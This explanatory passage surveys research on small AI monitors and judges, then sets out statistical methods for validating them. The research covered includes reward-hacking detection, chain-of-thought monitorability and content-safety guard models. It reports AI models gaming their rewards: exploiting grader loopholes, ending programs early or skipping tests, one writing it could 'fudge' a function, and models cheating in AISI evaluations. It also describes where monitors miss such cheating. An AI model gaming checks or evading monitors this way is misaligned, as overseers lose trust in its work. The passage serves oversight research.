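Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) made the cleanest comparison of monitor sizes in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training scores answers instead of doing the task. The monitors were three Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, so they shared a developer and generation.

To produce models that hacked, the researchers trained eight on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole. For four, the prompt gave away the correct answer, and for the other four, the grading program accepted some wrong answers. The researchers also trained honest counterparts without a loophole. All the models then answered the same problems with the loophole present, and the researchers kept the answers that earned full marks. They labelled a hacking model's answer as a hack if it no longer earned full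 marks once they closed or altered the loophole. Each monitor read the problem and the response, including the chain of thought, and used fixed criteria to decide whether the model had really solved the problem.

Larger monitors had a higher F1 with every model and both loopholes. However, the 72B monitor was not much better than the 14B one for a model five times the size. At the Fireworks AI rates given earlier, it would also cost 4.5 times as much per token. Accuracy levelled off similarly when judges checked answers against a key.

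All three monitors did worse as the hacking models became stronger. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the stronger models' better reasoning, which makes a hack harder to tell from honest work. They also point out that the watched models were much smaller than the largest monitor. The watched models included Qwen2.5 versions with 3 and 14 billion parameters, so even the 7B monitor was only moderately smaller than some of them. A small monitor watching a far more capable system would probably do worse than these results suggest, but the experiment can't show how much worse.

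A larger monitor can't make up for missing evidence, either. In a related test on mathematics, the 72B monitor's F1 levelled off at about 0.7, even though the model it monitored had only 3 billion parameters. On programming problems, a 32B monitor's F1 stayed below 0.1.

Wang and colleagues did better with a method that needs no larger model. They cut off the chain of thought at several points, forced the model to answer immediately, and measured how early it could earn the reward. A model that uses a shortcut can often earn it almost from the start, while one that is solving the problem needs most of its reasoning. The method reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 on the mathematics test and 0.6 on the programming test. However, it requires many extra answers from the monitored model and a way to score them, and it suits problems with checkable answers better than open-ended work.

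### A weaker model reading a stronger one's reasoning

Baker and colleagues tested a monitor that was clearly weaker than the model it watched. They had GPT-4o read the work of what was then OpenAI's most capable reasoning model while that model was being trained on programming tasks. The model was supposed to write code that passed a set of tests. Instead, it found that it could cheat by ending the program before all the tests had run or by causing the tests to be skipped, and both methods worked in nearly all the tasks.

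Once people knew about these two tricks, a simple text search could find them, so the researchers used its results to evaluate the monitors. When calculating precision, they counted an alarm as correct only if the search also found one of the tricks.

| Monitor | What it read | Recall, ending early | Recall, skipping tests | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
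| GPT-4o | Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Actions, outputs and reasoning | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

When GPT-4o could also read the model's reasoning, it missed 5% of the cheating instead of 40%. A monitor that sees only the code needs enough skill to tell whether it solves the problem. The chain of thought often contained the plan in plain words. In one case, the monitored model wrote that a genuine solution would be hard and that it could "fudge" the function being tested. A monitor can understand a sentence like that even if it couldn't have written the program, so checking becomes much easier than doing the task.

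GPT-4o-mini benefited far less. Even with the reasoning, it caught a fifth as much cheating as GPT-4o did without it. Baker and colleagues caution that GPT-4o-mini often gave no verdict at all, despite clear instructions, so its low recall may come more from trouble with a long prompt than from an inability to recognise cheating. Neither model's parameter count has been published, so the result can't isolate the effect of size.

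GPT-4o could probably have done better too, since the researchers used the first prompt they tried and no special training. In two missed cases they examined, the monitor described the cheating in its written report but excused it. A stricter prompt or a majority vote over several attempts might correct such errors, but would cause more false alarms or require more computation.

The precision figures are high mainly because the two tricks were so widespread. If cheating had occurred in one transcript in 1,000, precision would have been far lower at the same error rates. The figures also understate how often the monitor was right, because some alarms counted as false were about other real misbehaviour. The recall figures cover only the two tricks, which were easy to identify afterwards. The researchers say they found few other hacks that the monitor had missed, but they hadn't looked systematically.

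### How much does the reasoning reveal?

GPT-4o did well because the watched model tended to state its intentions. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied a setting where models seldom did. They trained three open models on three tasks with a reward that contradicted the instructions:

- The prompt set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it.
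- The model had to compare two responses that people liked equally, but the reward favoured the one written by Google's Gemini.
- The model had to write correct code, but the reward went to code that passed some of the tests and failed others.

The trained models followed the reward and violated the instructions in an average of 87% of their answers, compared with 5% for models trained on a correct reward. The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, is one of OpenAI's cheaper models. It flagged only 18% of the violations, even with access to the prompt, the intended goal and the chain of thought.

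A weaker monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, did worse than Luna. Yan and Hewitt scored the monitors in two ways, both of which roughly multiply the TPR by the share of harmless answers that the monitor does not flag. Luna averaged 0.13 and 0.17 on the two scores, beating GPT-4.1-mini by 0.09 and 0.12. Luna's scores were therefore about three times as high, though Yan and Hewitt describe the gains as small. All the improvement came from the word-limit and coding tasks, where the reasoning sometimes contained clues, such as a long list of topics to cover or a draft of the code. On the comparison task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini, Luna caught no more than GPT-4.1-mini.

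These scores may make the monitors look worse than they are. A monitor that flagged half of the answers at random would score about 0.25, higher than Luna, because monitors that seldom raise an alarm score low. The monitors also couldn't see the final answers, where a program that counts words would have caught every violation of the word limit. The experiment measures how much the reasoning reveals, but a real monitor should also look at the answers.

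Yan and Hewitt then changed the monitored models instead of the monitor. They had another model compare high- and low-scoring answers from the first round of training and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They retrained the models with this description in half of the prompts, which taught the models to mention the rewarded behaviour in their reasoning. The share of violations that Luna flagged rose from 18% to 85%. This gain was much larger than the gain from a stronger monitor, but false alarms also increased, especially on the comparison task.

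Reasoning is most useful to a monitor when the watched model can't do the task without writing the steps down. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tested this by editing the written steps and checking whether the model's answer changed to match. It reports that, on problems with four or more steps, every model up to 14 billion parameters needed the written chain, and larger models followed it more consistently. On two-step problems, larger models were increasingly able to answer without the written steps, so the researchers expect them to rely less on short chains. The 72B monitor in Wang and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. It did well when using the loophole took several steps of arithmetic, because the watched model had to write those steps out.

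A more capable model can do more reasoning steps without writing them down, so reading its reasoning may help a weak monitor less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining improves reasoning without a written chain, and that later training can give models more control over what they write. Neither finding directly measures how often monitors fail, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports pre-release tests of new models showing that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Early tests on software tasks suggest that misses become more common as the monitored system becomes more capable relative to the monitor.

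If a company upgrades a system but keeps the same small monitor, the monitor's TPR will therefore probably change. A small monitor from the same model family as the system may also make the same mistakes as the system, as related models tend to do.

### Content-safety classifiers

Companies also use small models to check prompts and answers for harmful content, such as instructions for building a weapon. Developers train these guard models only for this task and often publish results for several sizes. The task is easier than monitoring an agent because the harm is usually visible in the text.

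The next table compares versions of four guards. The first Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma figures come from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen team at Alibaba. The HaloGuard figures come from *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). The last two rows come from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts.

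| Guard | Test | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | English prompts, F1 | 88.1 (0.6B) | 90.0 (8B) |
| Qwen3Guard | English answers, F1 | 82.0 (0.6B) | 83.7 (4B) |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | Prompts, F1 | 90.9 (0.8B) | 92.1 (4B) |
| ShieldGemma | English prompts, F1 | 70.4 (9B) | 70.0 (27B) |
| ShieldGemma | English answers, F1 | 62.2 (9B) | 65.9 (27B) |
| ShieldGemma | 1,445 prompts, accuracy | 62.4% (2B) | 54.7% (9B) |
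| Llama Guard 3 | 1,445 prompts, accuracy | 59.9% (1B) | 48.4% (8B) |

HaloGuard gives the best evidence about size because its two versions share the same training examples and base model family. The larger version missed 7.8% of harmful prompts, and the smaller one missed 9.5%. HaloGuard's developers suggest running the smaller version on every prompt and sending borderline cases to the larger one.

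In the last two rows, the larger version is clearly less accurate. This may reflect a difference in strictness, since accuracy depends on each model's threshold between safe and unsafe. We would need TPRs at an equal FPR to tell whether the larger versions are worse at recognising harm.

Qwen3Guard shows how much strictness can matter. It has a third label, "controversial", which the user can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The averages in the table use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, but nobody can know in advance which mode will do better on real traffic. With strict mode on every benchmark, the averages for English prompts would be 84.7 for the 0.6B version, 85.6 for the 4B and 86.2 for the 8B. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real chatbot prompts, the 0.6B version scored 77.7 in loose mode, while the 8B version scored 68.9 in strict mode.

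Guard models' scores differ more between developers than between sizes. *Exstill* (2026), a paper from a chip maker, reports that Meta's 12B Llama Guard 4 scored 13 to 15 F1 points below a 4B guard in English. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a 0.3B classifier that came within 1.4 points of the best of several much larger guards. Its developers conclude that training data and specialisation matter more than size. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the 0.6B version of a new guard came second on general benchmarks for prompts, ahead of the 4B Qwen3Guard, but the 8B version came first. All three papers present their developers' own guards as strong competitors, so small leads deserve little weight.

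*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark in which guards judge both a model's reasoning and its final answer, includes two guards with the same size and base model, YuFeng-XGuard-8B and Qwen3Guard-8B. YuFeng-XGuard had 2.8 million training examples and Qwen3Guard had 1.19 million. YuFeng-XGuard had the higher F1 on both the reasoning and the answers. The extra data is a likely cause, though the two training sets may also differ in quality.

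High F1 scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a guard detects rare harm. A guard with precision and recall of 0.90 on a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful has an F1 of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10. With the same recall and false positive rate on 100,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, it would catch 90 harmful prompts and raise 9,990 false alarms, and its F1 would be about 0.02.

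Scores can also fall sharply on unfamiliar prompts. The comparison of ten guards used 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new ones, and all ten were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy but the largest drop, 57.2 percentage points. A 5-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite had the smallest, 6.3 points. The new set is small and may contain a different mix of harmful and harmless prompts, which would explain some of the difference. But Qwen3Guard-8B's drop is far larger than any gain from size in the table, so a guard's public benchmark score is a poor basis for choosing between small and large versions.

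## How should a small judge be tested before it is relied on?

A team should test a small judge on human-labelled items like those it will see in use, and should count its misses and false alarms separately. Showing that a judge catches more than 90% of bad items takes at least 29 known bad items, and usually well over 100. The test has six steps:

1. Write down the decision that the labels will serve.
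2. Collect human labels on a sample that covers every system under comparison and includes enough rare cases.
3. Estimate the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) separately for each system.
4. Compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another.
5. Set the threshold on one part of the sample and test it on another.
6. Repeat the test when the judge, its prompt or the judged system changes.

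### Start from the decision

A leaderboard, a screener and a monitor can tolerate different errors, so the team should write down acceptable error rates before seeing any results. Otherwise it may settle on whichever measure makes the judge look good.

Allegro measured weighted kappa as well as accuracy when it tested small models for labelling Polish product searches. PLLuM 8B had an accuracy of 0.84, close to the 0.87 of Gemma 4 26B, the model Allegro preferred. But PLLuM's weighted kappa was only 0.17, compared with 0.69 for Gemma. In one set of labels that Allegro published, 82% of the products were exact matches, so a judge that labelled every product an exact match would have had an accuracy of 0.82.

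High agreement with people isn't enough to show that a judge is reliable. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that run significance tests on a judge's raw scores. With many agreement measures for numeric scores, false findings were most likely when agreement was almost perfect. This may be because an accurate judge has little random error, so even a slight bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

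### Draw the sample

A random sample of each system's output shows how the judge handles ordinary items, but it may contain few rare ones. If one transcript in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, people would have to read about 29,000 to find 29 bad ones. Testing a monitor therefore also requires a set of known bad cases, taken from past incidents or from deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour. Known cases may be easier to catch than those nobody has noticed, so a TPR measured on them is probably too high.

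Human labeling mistakes also distort the test results more when bad cases are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts are bad, and a human reader finds all ten but also wrongly labels 1% of the harmless ones bad. About half of the transcripts labeled bad are then harmless, so a perfect judge would appear to have a TPR of 0.5. A second person should check every item that the first one labels bad.

Some teams divide the items into groups before sampling, for example by how confident the judged model was in its answer. Choi, Kuai and colleagues simulated this in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), using GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions. With 200 human labels, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when the labels were divided among the groups in proportion to their size, and 4.6 points when they were divided equally.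 A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so dividing the labels equally was worse than not grouping the items.

The test sample must not include items that the team used to write or choose the prompt. To test the risk of choosing a prompt by its score, Thomas and colleagues randomly split their documents in half 1,000 times, each time picking the best of 42 paraphrases on one half. In 989 of the splits, that paraphrase also beat the original prompt on the other half. Choosing a prompt this way therefore seems safe, but only the half not used to choose it gives a fair estimate of how good the prompt is.

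### How many cases are enough?

To show that a judge's TPR is above 0.9, the team needs a result that would be unlikely if the TPR were 0.9 or lower. A judge with a TPR of exactly 0.9 catches all of n independent cases with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 29. A judge that catches 29 out of 29 therefore passes with 95% confidence. If it misses any, the team needs to test it on more cases.

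| Misses allowed | Known bad cases needed | Chance that a judge with a true TPR of 0.95 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |
| 5 | 103 | 59% |
| 10 | 167 | 78% |

A test with 29 cases would reject most judges that are good enough. With 167 cases, a judge can miss ten and have an observed TPR of 0.94, with the lower limit of the one-sided 95% interval still just above 0.90. The cases also have to vary, because 167 examples of the same trick are weak evidence of whether the judge catches other tricks.

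Showing a very low FPR takes many more items. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's FPR is below 0.1%, you need about 3,000 harmless transcripts, with no alarms on any of them. If misbehaviour is rare, this needn't take much human time, because nearly all the transcripts are harmless and people only have to read the ones the monitor flags.

### Measure each system separately

If a team compares two systems, it needs to know whether the judge makes errors at different rates on them. In the earlier example with a true gap of 0.1, an FPR difference of more than 0.12 would reverse Judge A's ranking, and one of more than 0.04 would reverse Judge B's. The number of irrelevant results that people must label from each system to estimate the difference within a given margin is roughly:

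labels per system = 2 × FPR × (1 − FPR) × (1.96 / margin)²

This gives about 85 for Judge A and 1,150 for Judge B. A poor judge may save so little human work that the team would do better to label the systems' results by hand.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example of what happens when a team skips this step. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a discrimination of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on only one of the models widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). With error rates measured separately for each model, the estimated gap was close to zero, but the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

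Similar error rates don't guarantee that a shared correction is reliable either. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in the judge's discrimination was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Compare with people and set the threshold

At least two people should label the same items without seeing each other's answers or the judge's. The team can then compare the judge's agreement with each person to the agreement between people. One person's labels can also change over time. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which assessors who saw a document again repeated their first label only 52% of the time.

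When the judge and a person disagree on a label, a third person can decide who was right. The team should also recheck some of the labels on which the judge and the first person agreed, because rechecking only the disagreements misses the mistakes that both made and so makes the judge look better than it is.

If the judge gives scores, the team can then choose a threshold. For a screener, the threshold should keep enough of the known relevant items, and for a monitor, it should hold false alarms to a number reviewers can handle. The threshold will look better on the items used to choose it than on new ones, so the team has to measure TPR and FPR again on items it has set aside. Testing a very strict threshold also requires a large sample, because with 1,000 harmless transcripts, an FPR of 0.1% is a single false alarm.

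### Repeat the test after a change

A team can test a new judge or prompt on items it has already labelled with little effort. When the judged system changes, the team needs to label new outputs, because the new version's errors or misbehaviour may be harder to detect. Testing a monitor on known bad cases from the new version can reveal a drop in its TPR that, as noted earlier, the number of alarms would not show.

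### Correcting a measured rate

Once the team knows the judge's error rates, it can use the formula given earlier to correct the share of items that the judge flags:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose 30% of the items are relevant. Judge A flags 38% of all items and Judge B flags 66%, and the formula correctly estimates 0.30 from both figures. If each judge's FPR is really 0.02 higher than the team assumed, the estimates become about 0.28 for Judge A and 0.22 for Judge B. Errors of this size are normal, because an FPR estimated from 100 irrelevant items has a standard error of 0.04 for Judge A and 0.05 for Judge B.

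The correction can even be less precise than ignoring the judge. Suppose people label a random 100 items and find 30 relevant, and the judge labels an unlimited number. These are the approximate 95% margins on the estimated share of relevant items:

| Method | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.09 | ±0.09 |
| Correction formula | ±0.13 | ±0.46 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.07 | ±0.09 |

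The formula does badly because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the direct evidence that people found 30 of the 100 items relevant.

Choi and colleagues found the same problem with real judges. They had eight models check one another's answers, in 56 pairings. The correction needed fewer human labels than a plain random check in only six pairings on a text benchmark, and in none on a benchmark with images. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, but the correction needed four times as many human labels as the plain check. The best case was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where the correction needed about a third fewer labels. Even that saving is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that automated labels are free and that people check the ideal mix of right and wrong answers.

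The result also depends on the task. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none made the corrected estimate more precise than one based on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini did improve precision on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

The formula's main advantage is that the labelled items don't have to contain the same share of relevant or bad items as the data being judged. A monitoring team can estimate TPR from a collection of known bad cases and still correct the rate of bad items measured in normal use. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same in both settings, which is doubtful if the known cases are unusually easy.

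### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, described earlier, adjusts the judge's average by its average error on the human-labelled items:

estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human label − judge's label) on the labelled items

*Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to search evaluation. The paper applies it to a system's score on each query instead of to single labels, so it also works for ranking metrics such as DCG, which is nDCG without normalization. The margin of error depends on how much the judge's error varies from query to query. If that variation is large, the basic method can be less precise than using human labels alone.

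Newer versions multiply the judge's contribution to both terms by a weight, usually between 0 and 1. In the 100-label example, the best weight is about 0.53 for Judge A and 0.19 for Judge B. A poor judge therefore has little influence and the result stays close to the human estimate, so Judge B's margin in the table is no worse than the margin for human labels alone. The weight is also an estimate, and it can be unreliable when there are few human labels. Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

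Arawjo also suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and rejecting it below 0.2. With 30% of items relevant, Judge A's figure is 0.32 and Judge B's is 0.04, so Judge A is borderline and Judge B fails. *The RAT* (2026) evaluates systems that search for documents and then write answers. In that paper, adding 5,000 automated labels to 200 human ones narrowed the interval only from 0.094 to 0.080, because the judge had a high FPR.

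*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) compared a small and a large judge on Amazon product searches. With only 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error of the search system's precision was 4.45 percentage points. Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.50 and cost $946, while using the smaller Claude 3 Haiku reduced it to 3.86 and cost $79. By these figures, Sonnet's labels reduced the error as much as about 18 extra human-labelled queries would, and Haiku's as much as about 10, so Haiku was far better value. However, another table in the paper gives errors of 4.45 and 4.80 for the two judges with the same numbers of queries, which would mean that neither judge reduced the error.

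The paper also reports a successful use at Amazon, which compared the existing search in an Indian shopping service with two systems that rewrote customers' queries. People labelled 100 queries and Sonnet judged 8,400. Under a strict standard of relevance, the combined estimate for the first four results ranked the first rewriting system above the second. A live test gave the same order, with daily sales up 4.1% for the first system and 1.7% for the second. But the 100 human-labelled queries alone also gave that order, and when the researchers counted only the first result or the first two, under the same standard, the combined estimate put the second system slightly ahead. The live test therefore supports the choice of system but provides little evidence about the value of the automated labels.

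Prediction-powered inference needs human labels on the same kind of items the judge will label. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, warns that the correction may become less accurate if searches change over time. Most versions also assume the team chooses which items to label without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier votes influence which models people compare next. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends devoting a larger share of the human labels to types of items where the judge's ratings are less predictable.

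### Checks at Bing, Allegro and AISI

Bing collects reference labels, mostly from searchers. At the time of the study by Thomas and colleagues, these included about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result, in roughly ten languages. Each week, trained assessors relabel a sample of the items the model recently labeled, and a team investigates any change in how often or where the assessors and the model disagree. Large changes are rare, and the team sides with the model as often as with the assessors.

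Bing also has the model relabel a fixed set of queries regularly. Since the queries don't change, a shift in the labels points to a change in the judge or the software around it. The weekly sample can also reveal new kinds of search that the judge handles badly. As the models improved, Bing had to build harder reference sets because the old ones no longer showed which judges were better.

Allegro put more of its effort into the human labels. Two people labelled each product independently, and an expert settled disagreements. About 30 experts worked on more than 380,000 labels in four languages. Allegro tracked agreement between annotators (kappa) from task to task, and agreement rose after the company gave them feedback and more detailed guidelines.

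These labels let Allegro test each judge by language and by grade. Gemma 4 26B slightly outperformed the company's cloud model in Polish, with a weighted kappa of 0.69 against 0.67, but did worse in Czech, with 0.52 against 0.58. A test only in Polish, the language with the most labels, would have missed the weaker Czech result. Allegro still recommends the cloud model for Czech, Slovak and Hungarian.

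AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the cheating monitor mentioned earlier, which AISI tuned to reduce false alarms and tested on known cases. It covers cybersecurity tests in which AI models must find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. The monitor reads the full record of a model's reasoning and actions and labels both the whole attempt and individual steps.

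AISI reports its counts as lower bounds. If the flagged cases are real, these are enough to support its finding that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat. They are weaker evidence for its finding that cheating shows no clear trend with capability, because a real increase could go unnoticed if the monitor misses a larger share of the cheating by more capable models. Detecting this would require a separate TPR for each model. However, AISI also has people review the transcripts for all its published capability evaluations.
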